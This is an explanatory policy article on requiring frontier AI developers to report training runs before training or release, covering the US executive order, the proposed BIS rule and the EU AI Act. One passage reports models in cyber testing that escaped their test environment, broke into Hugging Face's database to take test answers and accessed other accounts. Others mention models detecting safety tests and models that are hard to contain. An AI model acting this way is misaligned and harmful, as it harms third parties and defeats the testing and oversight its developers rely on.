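# Mandatory reporting of frontier AI training runs before training and before release

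## What is a training-run report, and when can it be required?

A training-run report is an AI developer's statement to a government about a large training run, the sustained computation that produces a new model or substantially changes an existing one. Proposals to require these reports cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Few companies can build these models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science for policymakers.

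Governments have usually learned about frontier AI models late. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), before October 2023 only the companies knew the details of their training runs, and the US government typically heard of an advanced model after its public announcement. A reporting duty informs the government earlier, and how much earlier depends on which of several events in the model's development triggers the duty.

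### From plan to release

Before training begins, a developer collects and filters data, decides on the model's design and secures computers. The first phase of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which some developers own and others rent. By the time the chips are in place, the developer can estimate how much computation the run will take.

That estimate is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation on numbers stored in a format that allows decimals. Training computation is the total number of operations, whereas chipmakers advertise speed, in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 50,000 such chips ten and a half weeks. In practice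 it would take longer, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

Lawmakers decide who must report by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Most laws so far set it at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using later tests to judge how dangerous those models are. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats computation as a simple but imprecise stand-in for capability.

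A report that arrives before a training run starts is a pre-training notice. At this planning stage, a government can ask about the computers, the run, or both. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered both. It required companies to disclose large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power, and to notify the government of planned and ongoing work on frontier models.

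The "pre-training" in "pre-training notice" means before any training begins, although engineers use the word for the first and largest phase of training.

In that first phase, here called base training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies commonly do this to see how training is going, and suggests that it may make sense to require assessments partway through. Such assessments rely on evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks to find out what it can do or how it behaves,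 such as whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon. A report could be due at a particular checkpoint, or on the day the total compute used so far passes a threshold.

Post-training turns the base model into something a company can sell. Engineers train it further on chosen examples, reward it for good answers and penalize it for bad ones (reinforcement learning), and test it between rounds until the results meet their specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this phase and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. A government that received a forecast before base training might therefore want a revised one at this stage. A developer can also post-train an old base model again months later, without new base training,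 so a reporting law has to specify whether that counts as a training run.

The company can then use the model internally before any customer sees it, which is called internal deployment. This may happen a few weeks before release, or the company may have no plans to release the model. Anderljung and colleagues point out that companies often use models internally and test them with crowdworkers first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also keep a model to itself and sell only the intellectual property that the model helps to produce. A reporting duty tied to release would never apply to such a model, but one tied to internal deployment would.

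Next, the developer often gives selected partners (private customers or outside testers) access to the model ahead of the public. By then the developer has usually built a larger system around it, with content filters, web access and a chat window. A pre-release notice is a report that reaches the government after training has started but before the developer offers the model outside the company. It must therefore arrive before partners get access, which may be well ahead of the public launch.

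The developer then releases the model to the public through an app, through a paid API that other companies' software can use, or as weights that anyone can download. A government that receives its first report at this point learns about the model hardly any sooner than the public. The stages overlap, and developers keep updating models after release, so a statute that requires a report "before training" or "before release" has to define which event it means.

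### Three bodies that test or supervise models

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the Commerce Department, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and still lacked permanent legal standing as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which has caused some confusion (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

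The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does similar testing for the British government. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, which requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Notice, report, access, approval

People use "reporting" loosely to cover very different duties for developers. The lightest is notice, where the developer tells the government that a run will happen. The notice can be a few lines giving the company's name, a start date and the expected number of FLOP. The lead period is the time between the notice and the event it describes.

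A substantive report also sets out what the developer expects the model to be able to do and how it will manage the risks. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight kinds of information that such a report could include, from training dates to security measures. Assessing a risk is separate from reporting it. In October 2026, NIST (the standards agency that houses CAISI) and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include completing a structured risk assessment before a training run and starting the run only once the company's leaders are content to go ahead. A developer could follow that advice without sending the government anything.

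Even a long list of reporting duties can stop short of letting anyone else look at the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the requirements on companies into four categories:

- notifying the government before a frontier training run;
- informing it about physical security and cybersecurity;
- reporting large data centers and large foreign cloud-computing jobs;
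- sharing the results of safety tests.

A company could do everything on that list and still keep outside testers away, because the test results can be its own.

Access means that outsiders test the model themselves, so it cannot begin before there is a usable checkpoint. The access window is the period before release when testers can work on the model. CAISI gets its access by agreement. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so the testers can see what the underlying model can do.

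Developers may be slow to provide the access they promise. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before deployment. Nearly six months later, three of them had yet to give the British institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Under pre-approval, training or release may not go ahead until a regulator consents. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full version, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. It covers any model whose planned computation exceeds a large threshold. Before training, the developer needs a "Training Authorization", which covers the details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and verification of the agreed safety and security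 measures. While the model trains, the regulator sets out the requirements for legal deployment and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and may deploy the model only if the results satisfy the requirements. The scheme includes notice, reporting and testing, but also requires the regulator's approval for the work to proceed.

A government body that tests AI systems has no such power unless a law grants it. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute would not designate any system as safe and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions", Out-Law News reported.

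A fictional case shows how the duties to give notice, report and provide access differ. On March 1 a company writes to a regulator that it will begin a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on April 1. It has given notice, with a lead period of 31 days, but has disclosed nothing about what the model may be able to do. In May it sends a forecast of the model's capabilities and a security plan. Together these are a substantive report, but nobody outside the company has had access to the model. In September government testers get a late checkpoint for seven days and find that it is much better at breaking into networks than forecast. The company releases the model the following Monday anyway. This complies with a law that requires only notice, a report and access.

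### Early forms of the proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, was an early call for a reporting duty on frontier developers and drew on older work about how regulators gather information. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, "registration and reporting requirements" to let regulators see how companies develop frontier models, and mechanisms to make companies comply.

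For the second of these, the paper lists several options. Regulators could encourage voluntary disclosure or mandate it, audit companies directly or through third parties, and protect whistleblowers. This discussion sets no deadline for a report. Before training, the paper would have developers predict the new model's capabilities, partly from experiments on small versions, and possibly make the start of the run conditional on safety and security milestones. It also discusses licenses for wide deployment and potentially for development. A development license could require a risk assessment before each new run. The paper considers licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and potentially too great a burden on the AI systems of 2023. It therefore contains all the elements of a pre-training report but does not bring them together. The executive order of October 2023 combined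 some of them by requiring companies to tell the government about planned work.

Companies made a related promise in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments (2024).

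In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), companies undertake to assess the risks of their models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agree to give trusted actors, including their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish, again "as appropriate". If no safeguard can keep a model's risk below the threshold a company has set, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

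These commitments are voluntary, and they commit companies mainly to assess risks and only loosely to report. No clause obliges a company to announce a training run before it begins. The companies affirm that they will use both internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behavior out of a model), and they promise to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks. But no clause entitles a government to test a model, and the company still decides whether to go ahead. Belfield later cited the clauses on assessment and sharing together as grounds for asking what companies should tell their governments before training starts.

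## Why ask for a report before training rather than before release?

A government that hears about a new model a few weeks before release can still test it and ask the company to wait. Advocates of a report months earlier, before training starts, therefore have to explain what the extra time is for. They have given five reasons: outsiders need time to prepare; a model can do harm before anyone releases it; a written plan gives the public something to hold the company to; governments want to know that nobody is training a frontier model in secret; and some decisions are much cheaper to change before the company has spent the money. Several of these reasons support a report at any point before release, but don't show that it has to come before training.

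### Time to prepare

Belfield argues most fully that early reports give others time to prepare. Evaluators have to find staff and build tests, and they can start sooner if they know when training will end. Cyber agencies, police forces, schools and job-retraining services may also have to adapt to what the model can do, and they tend to move slowly. A warning that arrives with the finished model leaves them too little time, so the company should give it before training. Belfield also argues that governments that are always catching up may overreact and restrict the wrong things.

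By mid-2026, investors and executives were complaining about late government decisions. Those quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions about access to frontier models. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but found it "hard to build when there's a moving target." Earlier notice might have made such decisions calmer, though officials would not necessarily make better use of six months' warning than of six weeks'.

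Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows the value of advance warning. The public first heard of the model through a leak of internal files, as The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores* reports. In April 2026 Anthropic held it back from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to more than 40 organizations. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months and wanted the security industry to know what was coming, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic thus gave some defenders time to prepare, but only after training and by its own choice. No one could have learned from a form with a start date and a FLOP count that hacking ability was about to rise sharply. The report would also have to forecast the model's abilities, and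 Belfield concedes that even careful forecasts miss surprises.

Someone also has to be free to act on the warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate frontier models before release, but a developer may release a model if CAISI misses a deadline. The institute objects that such a rule binds only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allow. Under such a deadline, even a report giving only a date would be useful, because CAISI could assign people before the clock starts.

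### Danger before release

David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that checks before release come too late for some risks. A company may build a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose to study it, and never release it, but thieves can still copy it and staff can let it out by mistake. Janků's example is the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model. He also expects capable models to recognize safety tests and behave well in them, which would make a last check before release less informative. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, as of 2024, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

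The clearest case for this argument is an accident during testing in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some safeguards reduced. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production database, where they took the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts at other services. A week later OpenAI said that the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

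Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes during internal testing, and UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

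A reporting duty tied to release would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A duty to report before training would have covered it if the run was large enough to count, and the government would then have known that such a model was coming. But this probably would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI failed in how it contained a test and how its staff interpreted an alarm, and the government could not have learned about either from a start date. Requiring a safety plan for testing before the first dangerous evaluation would address the problem more directly.

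The prototype was not the only unreleased model stronger than anything on sale. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

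These sources are anonymous, but Anthropic had already disclosed in August that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, reports tied to release will cover less and less of the frontier. That is a good reason not to wait for release, but a weaker reason to require a report before training, because a company can't use a model internally until training has produced something usable. The risk of theft is a stronger reason. Partly trained weights exist from the first checkpoint, so a security agency that wants to help protect them has to know about the run before it begins.

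### Plans on paper and secret runs

Belfield's argument from accountability depends more on timing. If a company states before training what capabilities it expects, which outside evaluators it has hired and how many weeks they will have, anyone who has seen the plan can check after release whether the evaluators got that time. A company that knows this has a reason to keep its word. Officials can also check the figures against one another. Larger runs produce more capable models in a fairly regular way (researchers call these patterns scaling laws), so the length of the run, the computation, the amount of data and the expected capability should roughly fit together. If they do not, the government can ask why.

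A company has to commit to its plan early, because a plan written afterward can just describe what happened. But a company that expects people to judge it by its plan has an incentive to write a vague one. For example, nobody can show that it broke a promise to give evaluators "adequate time". Letting the company choose what to report makes this worse. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says voluntary commitments oblige companies to share only what they want, when they want. The argument for early commitment therefore supports mandatory questions that require specific answers, but gives little support to a general duty to describe plans.

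Belfield also wants governments to have assurance that no unsafe, insecure or secret frontier run is under way on their territory. Mandatory declarations would tell a government which large runs are under way only if every company complied, and a company that wants to hide a run will not declare it. To detect undeclared runs, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* pairs notice with audits and with reports on how data centers use their chips.

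A duty to report before training makes an undeclared run a violation in itself, so whoever discovers it does not first have to prove that the model is dangerous. That person may well be an employee. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urged the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had proposed a reporting rule in 2024, to let individual staff and third parties submit reports as well.

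### Before the money is spent

Before training, a company decides what data the model will learn from, where it will train and how to guard the weights. These choices become harder to reverse once training starts, and some become nearly irreversible. Nobody can take back stolen weights, and it is far easier to leave biological sequence data out of a dataset than to remove what a model has learned from it. An agency should therefore raise any concerns before training starts. CFG's call to intervene before development relies on similar reasoning. Belfield makes the argument about security. RAND's highest security level requires tighter limits on access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff, and companies may need a government's help to meet it.

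Two cases from 2026 fit the argument. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the base training of a recent model to allow for more security. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of its forthcoming Astra model after discovering, much later in the process, that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. By then OpenAI had presumably paid for most of the training.

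Some safeguards belong at a later stage, however. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024) points out that companies apply many protections through a combination of the model and the application around it. Companies can still change content filters or customer checks in the week before launch. The case for reporting before training is therefore strong for data and security but weak for other safeguards.

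A second difficulty is that by the time a company can name a start date, it has usually collected its data and secured its chips. Thirty days' notice would therefore reach the government after the choices the notice is meant to influence. The 2024 BIS proposal would have required earlier notice. According to CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on any large model they intended to develop within the next six months.

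### What advocates have actually asked for

Proposals for early intervention differ in whether they suggest or require action. In the January 2025 paper, Belfield suggests that companies carry out their voluntary commitments by sharing information before a run, and lists what they "could share", publicly or with trusted partners such as their home governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, posted in July 2025, goes further. Companies would be "required to prenotify the government about planned frontier training runs" in its first phase, and authorities would halt runs that break the rules.

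In April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed that developers notify an oversight body "when developing a frontier model and prior to initiating training runs", according to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The framework covers models that use more than 10^26 operations and are either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Developers would also need a license before release, and the riskier the model, the fewer people they could share it with. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, the senators justify federal oversight as a whole by the danger that adversaries and terrorists will misuse advanced AI, but they give no separate reason for requiring notice before training.

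Perhaps that is why the same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, left it out of the bill they introduced in December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Under the bill, developers would report on their safeguards and cybersecurity, owners of large data centers would report their facilities, and companies would notify the Commerce Department before deployment. The department could then take up to 90 days to review the model and prohibit its release. The bill applies only to models "accessible to users in the United States", which seems to leave out a model that a company keeps to itself.

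Janků, of the Centre for Future Generations, wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to demand "pre-development safety guarantees". He does not specifically propose requiring developers to report projects in advance, but a government would need to know about a project before it could demand a guarantee.

### Notice stops nothing, and plans change

Under a rule that only requires notice, a company can file its form and then legally train a dangerous model. When US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in January 2024 that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model, she did not say what the government might do with the information. In an article reproduced by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called reporting an important step but added that "much more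 is needed".

The objection is correct but incomplete, because powers to act also fail when they don't cover the relevant systems. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. The bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and incidents that occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether it would cover the breach that prompted it.

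Reported plans are also unreliable, because developers lengthen runs, abandon them, or find partway through that a method works better than expected. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release, and it is unclear which of these would need their own notice. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that BIS had not properly defined a "training run" and asked for a list of exempt activities. IAPS, by contrast, said BIS should be able to request extra reports between the quarterly ones to catch sudden breakthroughs. Updates correct outdated plans but add paperwork.

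Other critics object to using a compute threshold to trigger reports. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls computation a poor measure of risk and proposes thresholds based on performance. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise noted in January 2024 that a model can be dangerous without crossing a compute threshold. Both are right that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. But nobody can measure a model's performance before training it, so ITIF's proposed thresholds could not trigger a report before training unless they relied on forecasts.

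### Burden and licensing

BIS estimated that its rule would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied that this was too low. The Chamber said a report would require time from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, and forecast customer demand, as well as from lawyers. SIIA worried about start-ups, and also that BIS might be overwhelmed with data it could not use.

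333 hours is about eight weeks of one person's work. If the true figure were ten times higher, it would be about 20 months, at companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model. Belfield replies that developers already have the information because they plan runs of this size carefully. That seems right for the companies above the threshold, and few start-ups can afford to cross it. Leaked trade secrets would be a separate cost, and the trade groups wanted firm guarantees of confidentiality.

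The three groups wanted the reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. None asked BIS to drop them. Less frequent reports would undo much of the advance notice. If a company files each January on its plans for the next six months, a run it conceives in March and starts in August goes unreported until the following January, when it may be over.

The deeper worry is that reporting could lead to stricter regulation. The trade association NetChoice, in its *Comments on DOC NPRM Docket No. 240119 0020 RIN 0694 AJ35* (2024) on a separate rule for cloud providers, warned that reporting on large models could chill innovation and that America does not need an "FDA for AI". Critics who share this worry can quote Belfield, who writes that notice could evolve into mandatory risk assessments and "in time" into pre-approval of particular runs, as regulators already require for rocket launches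 and certain high-risk biological experiments.

Some lawmakers also propose licensing. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are pushing with Senator Bernie Sanders, would in effect require a permit from a new federal department for work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes an Axios report.

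The record so far does not show reporting requirements growing into approval requirements. The senators dropped notice before training and kept the power to prohibit a release. LawAI judged in 2024 that the BIS reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration scrapped them, and President Trump soon revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for those requirements. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require permits without building on an existing notice duty. Still, an agency that already receives every company's plans would find it easier to start approving them, and a legislature that wants only notice would do well to write that limit into the statute.

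### Foreign rivals

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that Congress must make sure the country is ready "to win the computational revolution" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). SIIA raised a similar concern about the BIS rule, warning that oversight should not leave American innovation behind in a competitive world. The underlying argument is that national strength depends on leading in AI, that rules on development slow domestic firms, and that foreign rivals face no equivalent rules. An article in Lawfare argues that early regulation also entrenches the large companies at home that are best able to comply, and so deprives the public of new products.

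This concern matters only to the extent that notice delays training. Unless the law imposes a waiting period, a company can start training the day after it files. Waiting weeks for approval with tens of thousands of chips idle, by contrast, would be a real handicap. It is also not obvious that notice entrenches incumbents, since a high compute threshold puts the paperwork on them and exempts smaller challengers until they reach it. National security is also a reason for early notice, because a rival who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. Belfield expects early notice to help national cyber agencies deter and prevent espionage against the datasets and the computing cluster.

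### Regulating internal use instead

Some people who share the advocates' fears would apply the duty at a different point. If the danger comes from companies using powerful models internally, the obvious time to regulate is when that use begins. Amodei's proposal includes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require developers to tell the federal government confidentially about the growing automation of their research, and would let the government go to court to block development, internal deployment or outside use. Its blueprint covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 FLOP, so starting a run helps determine whether a company is covered. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026)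 describes the group's plan as giving Washington a closer look at AI's part in building new models.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a broader alternative in which the law would regulate large developers as organizations and put less emphasis on individual models. This avoids having to decide which of a hundred exploratory versions needs its own notice.

These approaches fit the evidence on internal models better than notice before each training run does. By the time a company starts using a model, it can report what the model does, whereas before training it could only guess. But these approaches give evaluators less help in planning their year, and they come too late to affect the company's earlier choices about data. Which models they cover also depends on how the law defines use. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a rule that began with internal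 deployment would have missed them unless it counted testing as deployment.

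## Which governments have required notice of training runs?

The United States and the European Union have both required developers to report large training runs before the runs finish. Only the European requirement is still in force. The American one lasted from October 2023 to January 2025, and its most detailed version was proposed but never adopted. That version would have covered companies' plans for the next six months and let officials question them in detail about planned models. The EU requires much less, but its requirement is statutory, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it.

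### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

President Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as designing biological weapons or automating cyberattacks, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing those abilities.

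Each company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be good at dangerous tasks, so this definition alone could not trigger an early report. The order set interim compute thresholds, which applied until the department wrote its own. A model counted if training it took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

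Owners of large computing clusters had to report too. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That speed requires about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. A company that took longer to reach that total with 50,000 of the same chips would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

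The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The government would have learned about some foreign training runs through these reports.

Biden based these requirements on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer it. The Act expressly allows him to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. An earlier order had passed this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey important industries.

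Relying on the Act let the government ask its questions without waiting for Congress. The Act also forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to national defense. But BIS had to justify its questions on defense grounds. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers would build AI models into their products, and that officials therefore needed to know how many companies were developing the models, how reliable the models were, how well companies guarded them and whether adversaries could use them to make weapons.

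The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, traced the order to broader worries about algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, and noted that the order's testing and reporting duties rested on a Cold War defense law. Those duties fit a defense law better than the broader worries do, because the red-team results that companies had to report concerned weapons, hacking, influence operations and self-replication, not discrimination or jobs.

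The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent its first survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models had to answer it. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the survey as a pilot. Because the answers are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any company disclosed a run before starting it.

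### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the survey routine. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center, so the rule might have covered clusters spread over several sites.

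Companies would have followed these steps:

1. By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, the company emails BIS to identify any run or cluster above the thresholds that it plans in the next six months. The April 15 email, for example, covers plans up to October 15.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 calendar days to send a new version, and BIS can repeat this until it is satisfied.
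4. If BIS needs something clarified, the company has seven calendar days to reply, although it may ask for longer.
5. A company with nothing more to report confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, and can then stop.

The amount of warning BIS received would have depended on when the company planned the run. A company that planned in early April to start a run in mid-October would have given BIS six months' notice. If it decided in late April to start on July 1, BIS would not have learned of the run until July 15, two weeks after it began. Companies probably need more than ten weeks to organize most runs of this size, so most would have appeared in at least one filing before they started.

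The email only had to identify the run, however. The useful details would have come in the answers to BIS's questions, and BIS had no deadline for sending those. Suppose a company reported on April 15 that it would start training on June 1. If BIS sent its questions two weeks later, the answers would be due on May 29. If BIS took a month, they would be due in mid-June, after training had begun. Either way, the company could start on time, because the rule gave BIS no power to delay a run.

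BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which covers both base training and later fine-tuning. But it applied the threshold to each run and did not say how to add up several runs on the same model. A company that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on base training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning could have argued that it did not have to report either run, although the two totaled 1.2 × 10^26.

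A company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model, so any deterrence would have come from the threat of prison and the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

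BIS had asked in particular for comments on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the data, and where it should set the thresholds. Trade groups and ITIF objected to parts of the plan, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted stronger powers for BIS. BIS never responded to the comments in a final rule.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposal in mid-November 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. That removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act unchanged. A later president could therefore restart the surveys without a new AI law if Congress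 keeps renewing the Act, and a successor could stop them again. Trump's 2026 order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409, aims for voluntary oversight.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's notification duty is part of the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, so a new Commission president cannot quickly cancel it. Article 51 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or that the Commission has designated as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The total includes compute used for base training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data.

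Article 52 puts the reporting duty on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Because the duty also applies once it is known that the threshold will be met, a notice can fall due before training starts rather than only during training.

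The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 52, dated July 27, shows no change to the notification duty.

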